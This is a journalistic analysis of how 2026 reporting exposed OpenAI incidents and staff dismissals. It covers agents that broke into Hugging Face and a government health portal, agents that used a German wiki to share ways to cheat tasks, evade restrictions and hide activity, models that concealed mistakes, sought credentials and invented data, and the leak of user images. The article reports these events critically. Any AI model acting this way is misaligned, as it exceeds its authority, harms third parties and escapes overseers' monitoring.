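On May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to act, and they found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). A reporter explained on PBS that the judge had held a trial partly because the two sides disagreed about when Musk knew. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. A separate claim that Microsoft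 had helped OpenAI betray the charity also failed.

The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission or whether Altman was a liar. As the blogger Atrios (2026) put it in *Can They Both Lose*, Altman "wasn't exactly exonerated". The verdict doesn't count against the New Yorker article, since Musk's delay in suing has no bearing on what Altman told his board.

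The verdict also did not settle who heard WilmerHale's findings. Farrow told The Verge that this could still come out if OpenAI went public, because shareholders could then use Delaware law, which governs many American companies, to demand the documents behind the review.

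## Reuters on incidents OpenAI had not disclosed, autumn 2026

On September 4, 2026, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken over a German wiki, a site whose visitors can edit its pages. According to their sources, OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing. Much of the evidence was on a public website. Farrow and Marantz, whose story five months earlier also concerned OpenAI's candor, had needed insiders' private papers to check what Altman had told his board.

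### The breach OpenAI did disclose

OpenAI was already answering questions about another incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to download, announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder came from its own tests. Its models had been working on a cybersecurity problem and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

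OpenAI announced who was responsible after Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in. The announcement therefore gave little indication of what OpenAI would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

On August 10, a group of 29 House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent Altman 23 questions in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). They asked how often in the past year an agent inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorized limits, whether in training, testing or internal use. They also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to the government, the public or anyone affected.

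OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient two days later, partly because OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" only in a footnote and did not describe them or say how many there were.

The footnote may not refer to the wiki. OpenAI could have meant the early stages of the Hugging Face incident, since the agents in that case first got past its internet controls on May 26. But if the people answering the August letter knew about the wiki, a complete answer would have included it.

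METR's outside review of the breach (2026) mostly covered the week of July 7 to 13, and earlier incidents during training were outside its scope. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work.

### What the researchers found on the wiki

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, found the activity in late August. After the Hugging Face breach, they had started searching the internet for other agents doing things their developers had not authorized. They had no access to OpenAI's systems, and nobody had tipped them off, as Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. According to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the team asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of sites agents might be able to write on, and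 its suggestions included early wikis.

The site they found, DseWiki, is for German-speaking programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. A moderator noticed the messages on June 2 and deleted them as spam, but the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history.

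Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half the users who signed the messages had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

None of these clues is conclusive, since anyone can sign a message "OpenAIResearcher" and Azure has many customers. The visits are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's staff had little reason to read an almost abandoned German wiki unless they thought it concerned them. The team also published its data, which Willison converted into a searchable database, so readers could examine the messages themselves.

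### What the anonymous sources added

The wiki could not show what anyone at OpenAI knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

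Some later coverage overstated these claims. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described the sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. Reuters called them only "people familiar with the matter", which can include former staff or contractors. It reported that they had described resistance to a wider inquiry, which is different from an order to stay silent.

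The public traces and the anonymous sources made each other more credible. Readers could not question the sources, but they could see from the wiki that there had been something for OpenAI to know about. The sources connected the agents to OpenAI more firmly than user names and Azure addresses could. The employees' visits also fit the claim that the company knew before the story came out. Only the claim about legal advisers depended entirely on the anonymous sources.

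OpenAI confirmed the main point the next day, saying its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company did not say when it had found out.

OpenAI may have known about the edits much earlier than August. Willison's timeline shows the editing stopping on June 22, and he presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman on September 9 that the researchers' work suggested OpenAI had known by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If so, someone at the company knew more than two months before the public did. But the tests might simply have ended on June 22, and agents returned for a last burst of edits on July 1 and 2.

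### Why the counts differ

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while other articles cited about 18,000 posts. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers identified roughly 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. Reuters's figure was a minimum for DseWiki alone, so it is consistent with both numbers.

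The numbers became less accurate as people repeated them. The Next Web attributed all 18,000 posts to the German wiki, and Blumenthal's letter rounded the total up to "nearly 20,000 posts" on that site. The difference hardly affects how serious the incident was. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week that began on June 16, an average of more than one a minute.

### What OpenAI told whom, and when

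The table combines the letters from Congress with Willison's timeline and the reports by Reuters and Fortune.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI told about the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| May 24 to July 2 | Agents write on DseWiki, with most of the edits in mid-June | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
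| August, at the latest | OpenAI officials know about the wiki, according to Reuters's sources | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| August 10 | House members ask about other incidents | |
| August 31 | OpenAI replies and mentions activity in May and June in a footnote | Congress, at most by implication |
| September 4 | Reuters and the researchers publish their findings | |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | The public |
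| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI | The Commission, on an unknown date |
| September 16 | OpenAI publishes rules for disclosing incidents and describes six more | The public already knew |

Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat who had signed the August letter, said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases and that it had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. The answer depends partly on when OpenAI sent its report to the Commission. That date is missing from the Commission's row because the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it before August 31, it told a European regulator about the wiki and then left it out of its reply to American lawmakers. If OpenAI sent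 it after September 4, Bores's accusation is wrong, but the company told the regulator only after Reuters had published the story.

### OpenAI's defense

Before Reuters published, an OpenAI spokesperson complained that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. The complaint is reasonable for a long technical document, and a reporter who wants a useful answer has a reason to show the company more of the evidence. But OpenAI could have checked its own records to see whether its agents had written on the wiki. It had also seen enough of the material to dispute one outside expert's claim that the agents' tampering with the site was a hacking attempt.

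The spokesperson also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The researchers agreed that a different group of agents was responsible. But the House members had asked about all unauthorized behavior in the past year, so this argument does not explain why OpenAI left the wiki out of its answer to them.

In its public statement of September 5, OpenAI treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, behavior that departs from what an AI system's developers intended, and said that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting such behavior. The company said it was "past time" to define when it would share incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models", according to the text in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

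Two days later Stan similarly criticized OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. A general warning that models sometimes evade oversight is useful to researchers, but DseWiki's moderator could not have learned from it where the messages were coming from, and it does not show how often such incidents happen. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

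OpenAI was largely right that there was no standard in the United States. No American law required it to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far would not have covered it. Johnston wanted legislators to extend those laws because "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. OpenAI had also signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that those deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI could therefore argue in good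 faith that it had no duty to report the wiki, but it did so anyway, which suggests it thought the rules might apply.

OpenAI also denied the claim about its lawyers, saying it was false that "our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison called this denial "quite narrow". Reuters's sources had described efforts to widen the investigation beyond one incident, and a legal team could support a thorough inquiry into Hugging Face while resisting a search for other cases. Later that month OpenAI said that its lawyers had not discouraged deeper investigation either, which directly contradicts the sources. Emails or meeting notes might settle the matter, but none are public.

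Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover something up when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. This is a good reason to doubt that there was an elaborate plan, but a weaker one to doubt that the company kept quiet, because evidence on a nearly abandoned wiki can go unnoticed for a long time. No outsider is known to have recognized it before late August, though a moderator saw it and took it for spam.

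### The disclosure framework

OpenAI had promised a framework within weeks and delivered it on September 16. Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

| Track | Deadline for publishing |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
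| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days reported |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership. The company says it will favor transparency even when it is not sure an incident is significant.

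If an employee had flagged the wiki on June 22, the day the main wave of edits stopped, OpenAI would have had to tell the public by June 30 on the fastest track, or by about July 9 on the middle one. Both dates fell before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face breach. But DseWiki belonged to someone else, and OpenAI could have called the case complex and put it on the slowest track, which had no firm deadline for disclosure. An employee who objected could have appealed only to people inside the company.

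The six new cases show that OpenAI was willing to reveal incidents that no reporter had exposed. Its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, invented earnings data and uploaded files to public websites. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was disclosing the cases voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards and regulations. Chen blamed the incidents partly on models improving faster than expected and partly on things OpenAI could have done better internally.

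Some of the disclosures were late. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behavior it had "observed in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October, 11 months before. Both can be true if OpenAI missed the behavior for around five months and first noticed it in spring. A deadline that starts when somebody flags a case does not speed up the disclosure of behavior nobody has noticed.

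### More websites, leaked images and an email to Australia

On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Slade Byrd said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period his group had first described. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list all the sites and explain why it had not disclosed them.

Jeff Horwitz, who had reported on Meta's chatbot rules, joined the two Reuters reporters for their next article. In *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported on September 25 that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI disclosed the leak that day but declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether any showed identifiable people. Most of the images were offline by then, and the company was pressing the sites hosting the rest to remove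 them.

The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on what people give ChatGPT. It excludes business customers' data but uses ordinary users' data unless they opt out. OpenAI says it first strips out names, contact details and other identifying information. Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that this process may miss some of this information and a model might then leak it. Without knowing what the 53 images showed, readers can't tell whether that had happened.

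The same article reported another incident, which Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese had revealed at the United Nations two days earlier. OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. Albanese said OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it on September 10 in an email to a general government inbox. He told Altman directly that this was unacceptable. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about improper activity, but the Australian case suggests some of those notices may not have reached anyone who could act on them quickly.

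Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that the company, outside researchers or Albanese had made public in the two months since July 21. One person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September, and the number was still rising. The two counts may not cover the same events, so the difference between them may not be the number still secret. OpenAI said its review would take months.

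Some of the activity was less alarming than it sounds. OpenAI said its models had taken information from the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but it had found no unauthorized access or security breach. Agents doing research naturally visit official sites for reliable information. But the nonprofit Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website run by the Department of Education. A long list of incidents is hard to interpret if it includes both failed attacks and spam.

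Two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation said that company lawyers had shaped it and that OpenAI had kept it unusually compartmentalized. Three others said that about 100 people had taken part in some way in the work on Hugging Face, and that evidence of other incidents had come up during it. This makes the September 4 report more plausible, because it explains how staff investigating one breach could have learned of the others. It also means that Reuters may have drawn on the same circle of people for both articles, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

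### How Anthropic's disclosures compare

The Hugging Face breach also prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search their records, and all three publicly reported that their agents had behaved in similar ways. On August 10, House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson that both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in recent weeks that their test models had hacked other organizations. They asked for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

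Anthropic had announced at least some of its cases within three weeks of OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also described the breach in detail by the end of August, but the public learned of the wiki from outsiders. The comparison favors Anthropic, although a company can disclose only what it has found, and the public cannot see how hard either company looked.

Casar was dissatisfied with both companies. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, he complained that Anthropic, too, had refused to release its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. Like OpenAI, it had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. Without those totals, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fewer incidents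 than OpenAI or had disclosed a larger share of them.

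## Anonymous sources and OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Reuters needed insiders to tell it what OpenAI had known about the German wiki, and insiders take a risk when they talk to reporters. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. All three deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has never said what the information was.

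### How an inside account becomes a published claim

A reporter and a source first agree on terms. If they talk on the record, the reporter may publish the source's name and words. On background, the reporter may describe the source's position but not name the source. On deep background, the reporter can't attribute the information to anyone, so it mostly serves as a lead to confirm elsewhere. Off the record, the reporter may not publish the information at all. Newsrooms define these terms a little differently, so a careful reporter spells them out before the source starts talking. An Apple spokesman told Adrienne LaFrance after an interview that it had been on background, but by then it was too late to set that condition.

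Many reporters give out a number on Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Kelsey Piper posted hers for former OpenAI employees who were still bound by their exit agreements. Signal can also delete messages automatically after a set time. But encryption doesn't protect messages if an employer looks at the phone, and a company may be able to see what its staff type on a work laptop.

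The reporter then has to find out how the source got the information. Someone who was in the room when an executive canceled a test is a better source than someone who heard about it later. Two people who heard about it from the same colleague count as one source, because the colleague may be wrong. A document is usually stronger evidence than a memory, but it may be an early draft or a fake. A second person who has seen the document can help verify it, and so can the company, as when Meta confirmed that its chatbot rules were genuine.

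Before publishing, the reporter sends the company the claims and a deadline to respond. This lets the company correct mistakes, but also warns it that somebody has been talking. In the article, the reporter then has to tell readers how the source knows without revealing who the source is.

| Wording | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| "People familiar with the matter" | The reporter thinks the sources could have known | Whether they saw the events, and whether they still work there |
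| "Sources close to" a company | Which side of a dispute they are probably on | Whether the company asked them to talk |
| "According to a memo obtained by" the outlet | A document supports the claim | What else the memo contains |
| "Declined to comment" | The company received the question | Whether the claim is true |
| "Did not respond" | The reporter asked | Whether the company had enough time to answer |

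Reporters sometimes describe a party's response more vaguely than they need to. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that three parties to a dispute had either ignored its questions or "declined to provide any on record response". Readers could not tell which parties had ignored the questions and which had declined, or whether any had answered on other terms, such as off the record.

### Sources with something to gain

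That dispute was about Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Murati fired Zoph, and OpenAI hired him. She told staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a publication that Fortune cites. Sources close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had allegedly shared confidential information with rivals, as Gizmodo recounts. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in a memo to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he might leave, and that Murati fired him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

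Each company had a reason to spread its version. Thinking Machines was losing senior people to a competitor, and OpenAI wanted its new employee to look respectable. Readers could at least tell from the phrase "close to Thinking Machines" which company the accusation favored. Simo's timeline fits both versions, because Murati could have fired Zoph for planning to leave or for something she discovered when he told her about it.

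Money can bias a source in either direction. Competition for AI researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). A researcher who holds shares in a lab loses money if a damaging story lowers their value, so that researcher's criticism is more credible than their praise. Someone who has moved to a rival may profit from the same story. A dismissed employee may have a grudge, but may also be the first person free to describe what happened.

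Editors can reduce these problems but can't remove them. An editor may insist on knowing the source's name before publishing, or ask for a second source who wants a different outcome. Many newsrooms refuse to print anonymous insults and limit anonymous sources to facts that somebody else could confirm or deny. Reporters can also disclose the source's interest, such as owning shares or working for a competitor, but the more they reveal, the easier it is for the company to work out who talked.

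### The three researchers and their letter

The Journal's first version of the October story named nobody. The newspaper later identified the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Other outlets repeated the Journal's account within hours, including Fox Business in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). None of them knew which organization had allegedly received the information.

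On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they had not told the media about their dismissals. If that is true, somebody else disclosed confidential personnel matters to the Journal by telling it that the three had mishandled confidential information.

Much of the letter concerns monitorability, meaning people's ability to check what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started an industry-wide paper arguing that this way of monitoring models was valuable and fragile. Korbak had since studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra series, had become harder to monitor.

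In September The Information published an article about this problem. The three deny being its source and say they don't know who was. They also say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. This gives them a plausible reason not to leak, but it doesn't prove that they didn't, since people sometimes leak information that harms their own projects. No published evidence connects them to the article.

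The three also posted separate accounts on X. The table combines these with their letter.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | This was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
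| Mikita Balesni | Agreements between companies on keeping models monitorable | The letter gives none | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal orally but not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI's complaint must be about what he told METR or how he told it, rather than the contact itself, since the company had brought METR in and made him the technical contact. Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires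 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak received no further details.

Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's mailbox when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She says the two sets of emails appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. If she is right, OpenAI should have her request to IT and her message to the executive. Her account also differs from the Journal's original allegation, which was about sharing information with an outside organization rather than opening an email. OpenAI's phrase "accessing and handling" is broad enough to cover both.

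### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a significant breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader praised their work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

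The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In their letter, they describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say that OpenAI was writing its internal rules "in real time". OpenAI could respond by publishing the relevant rule and the date it took effect, without revealing any secrets about its models. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had allegedly violated, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

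A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the sharing was part of the case. But when Forlini asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Both answers could be true if OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for different reasons, but it has described them together and said little about any one of them. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public, but OpenAI's silence leaves the remaining staff unsure what they are allowed to do.

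Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The timing gives this view some support, since CNBC found that all three had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on X in September. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for AI companies to pace their development, so the three were far from alone. Wang was more prominent than most because she had coined the term "pacing", but her prominence is weak evidence that OpenAI punished her for it.

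### The Signal chats

According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that Signal was automatically deleting their messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

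Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who want to hide something use them, but so do people who want privacy or worry about losing a phone. The messages that would show whether the researchers revealed a model's design may no longer exist, in which case the researchers can't use them to clear themselves either. OpenAI might have other evidence, such as a document that Greenblatt could have received only from the researchers, but it has not published any.

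The report about Greenblatt also complicates Korbak's account. METR and Redwood are separate organizations, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI had not hired Greenblatt or Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak's work for METR would therefore not explain his messages to Greenblatt, if those were why he lost his job. The Signal chats may be irrelevant if he lost it over METR instead. OpenAI has not said which conversations it objected to, what they revealed or how it got access to the phones.

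Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 about the dismissals of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what each researcher had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and gave Altman until November 13 to answer. They wanted him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

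The reported phone checks may matter more to potential sources than the outcome of this dispute. Reporters recommend the same app and often the same setting. If an employer treats disappearing messages as suspicious in themselves, a source's precautions may make them look guilty.

### Earlier leak investigations

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. The Information broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

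Details came out later, and only from one side. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz presented them as what had happened "at least according to Leopold". In the 2026 case, too, the press reported an accusation and OpenAI issued a vague statement before the researchers described what had happened. Korbak and his colleagues published their account within about a week, so reporters could ask OpenAI about specific claims while the story was still news.

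When Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021, it accused her of taking confidential documents, so people could argue about whether her reasons justified taking them. In OpenAI's case, people are still trying to find out what the alleged offense was.

AI labs have good reasons to investigate leaks. OpenAI has an "insider risk" team that guards secrets such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that the company dismissed some of that team's members and confirmed this to The Information. The October dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A company that has just found a suspected spy will probably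 be less forgiving of unexplained conversations.

Theft and whistleblowing can look alike to investigators. An investigator may start with a published article, list its facts and find out who had access to each one. If 60 people read a memo and 12 attended a meeting, only the few who did both could have described both firsthand. An AI model with access to a company's files and messages could make this comparison far faster than a person. It would also cast suspicion on innocent people, since a source may have heard about the meeting from someone who attended. Reporters can make the search harder by paraphrasing documents and leaving out details that few people knew, but readers then get less evidence.

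### Which disclosures the law protects

In the United States, legal protection for employees who reveal a danger to the public usually depends on whom they tell. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The law also overrides contracts that would prevent such reports. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators.

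SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A Meta employee who warned about flirtatious chatbots would probably not qualify. Other California employees can rely on a general law that protects reports of illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

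Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect a wider range of workers and cover failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people. Workers could report to federal regulators, Congress or their own managers, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. Like SB 53, it would not protect disclosures to the press.

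The European Union's whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the press, and the AI Act extends the directive to violations of the Act. Employees must normally report to a regulator first, with or without telling their employer, and may go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three to six months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that a regulator would fail to deal with the problem or expose them to retaliation.

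SB 53 probably covers Korbak because he worked on safety incidents, but METR is not among the recipients the law lists. If OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, the law may not help him, even if all of it was true and important. Balesni discussed his work with executives, who are on the list, but he would still have to show that he warned them of a danger the law covers and that the warning contributed to his dismissal. Lawmakers can describe the three as whistleblowers whether or not a court agrees.

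### A worrying test result

Suppose a safety tester at a lab in San Francisco finds that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Her manager plans to release it next week without a fix. The table shows how the rules would treat her report if she reasonably believes the danger is real. In the last column, she works in Dublin instead and thinks the release would violate the AI Act.

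| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if Congress passes it | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A government authority | Protected if she tells the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if she tells a federal regulator or Congress | Protected if she tells a designated regulator |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not clearly protected |
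| A reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the danger is imminent, or if earlier reports failed |

An employee may reasonably try her manager first, but that could achieve nothing. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times.

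If she then tells both the attorney general and a reporter, her position in California weakens. If the lab fired her, she would first have to show that her protected report contributed to the decision. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason, and her conversation with the reporter could be that reason. California's shield law lets the reporter refuse to name her in court without being held in contempt, but it does not stop the lab from searching its own records.

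She could also let the official recipient decide whether to publish, as OpenAI's whistleblowers did in 2024 when they gave Grassley their letter to the securities regulator.

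## Which outlets broke the stories

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers deny leaking information for an article published a month earlier by The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. Of 20 major stories about AI labs since 2020, most did not start in specialist outlets or newsletters and reach national newspapers later, though many people who follow AI believe that is how important stories emerge.

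| Date | Story | Outlet and reporter | Type | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2020 | Secrecy at OpenAI | MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao | Magazine | Nearly three dozen interviews |
| Dec 2020 | Timnit Gebru's exit from Google | The New York Times, Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi | Newspaper | Gebru's email to colleagues |
| Jan 2023 | Kenyan labelers' pay | TIME, Billy Perrigo | Magazine | Contracts and payslips |
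| June 2023 | The hidden market for labelers | The Verge and New York, Josh Dzieza | Magazine | Interviews with more than two dozen labelers |
| Aug 2023 | Missing pay at Remotasks | The Washington Post, Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato | Newspaper | 36 interviews, internal messages |
| Apr 2024 | OpenAI's first dismissals over alleged leaks | The Information | Trade publication | Anonymous sourcing |
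| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Vox, Kelsey Piper | News site | Contracts and letters |
| May 2024 | The computing power OpenAI promised | Fortune, Jeremy Kahn | Magazine | About six anonymous sources |
| July 2024 | Complaint about OpenAI to the securities regulator | The Washington Post | Newspaper | The whistleblowers' letter |
| July 2024 | Rushed tests of GPT-4o | The Washington Post | Newspaper | Interviews with insiders |
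| Apr 2025 | Shorter safety tests at OpenAI | Financial Times | Newspaper | Eight people familiar with the tests |
| Aug 2025 | Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, Jeff Horwitz | Wire service | Internal document |
| Sept 2025 | Google's raters | The Guardian, Varsha Bansal | Newspaper | Ten interviews, internal guidelines |
| Nov 2025 | ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users | The New York Times, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries | Newspaper | More than 40 interviews |
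| Feb 2026 | Anthropic's changed pledge | TIME | Magazine | Published policy, interview with an executive |
| Apr 2026 | Sam Altman's honesty | The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz | Magazine | Internal memos, more than 100 interviews |
| Sept 1, 2026 | A technique in OpenAI's Astra model | The Information | Trade publication | One anonymous source |
| Sept 4, 2026 | OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Reuters, Deepa Seetharaman and Raphael Satter | Wire service | Public edit history, anonymous sources |
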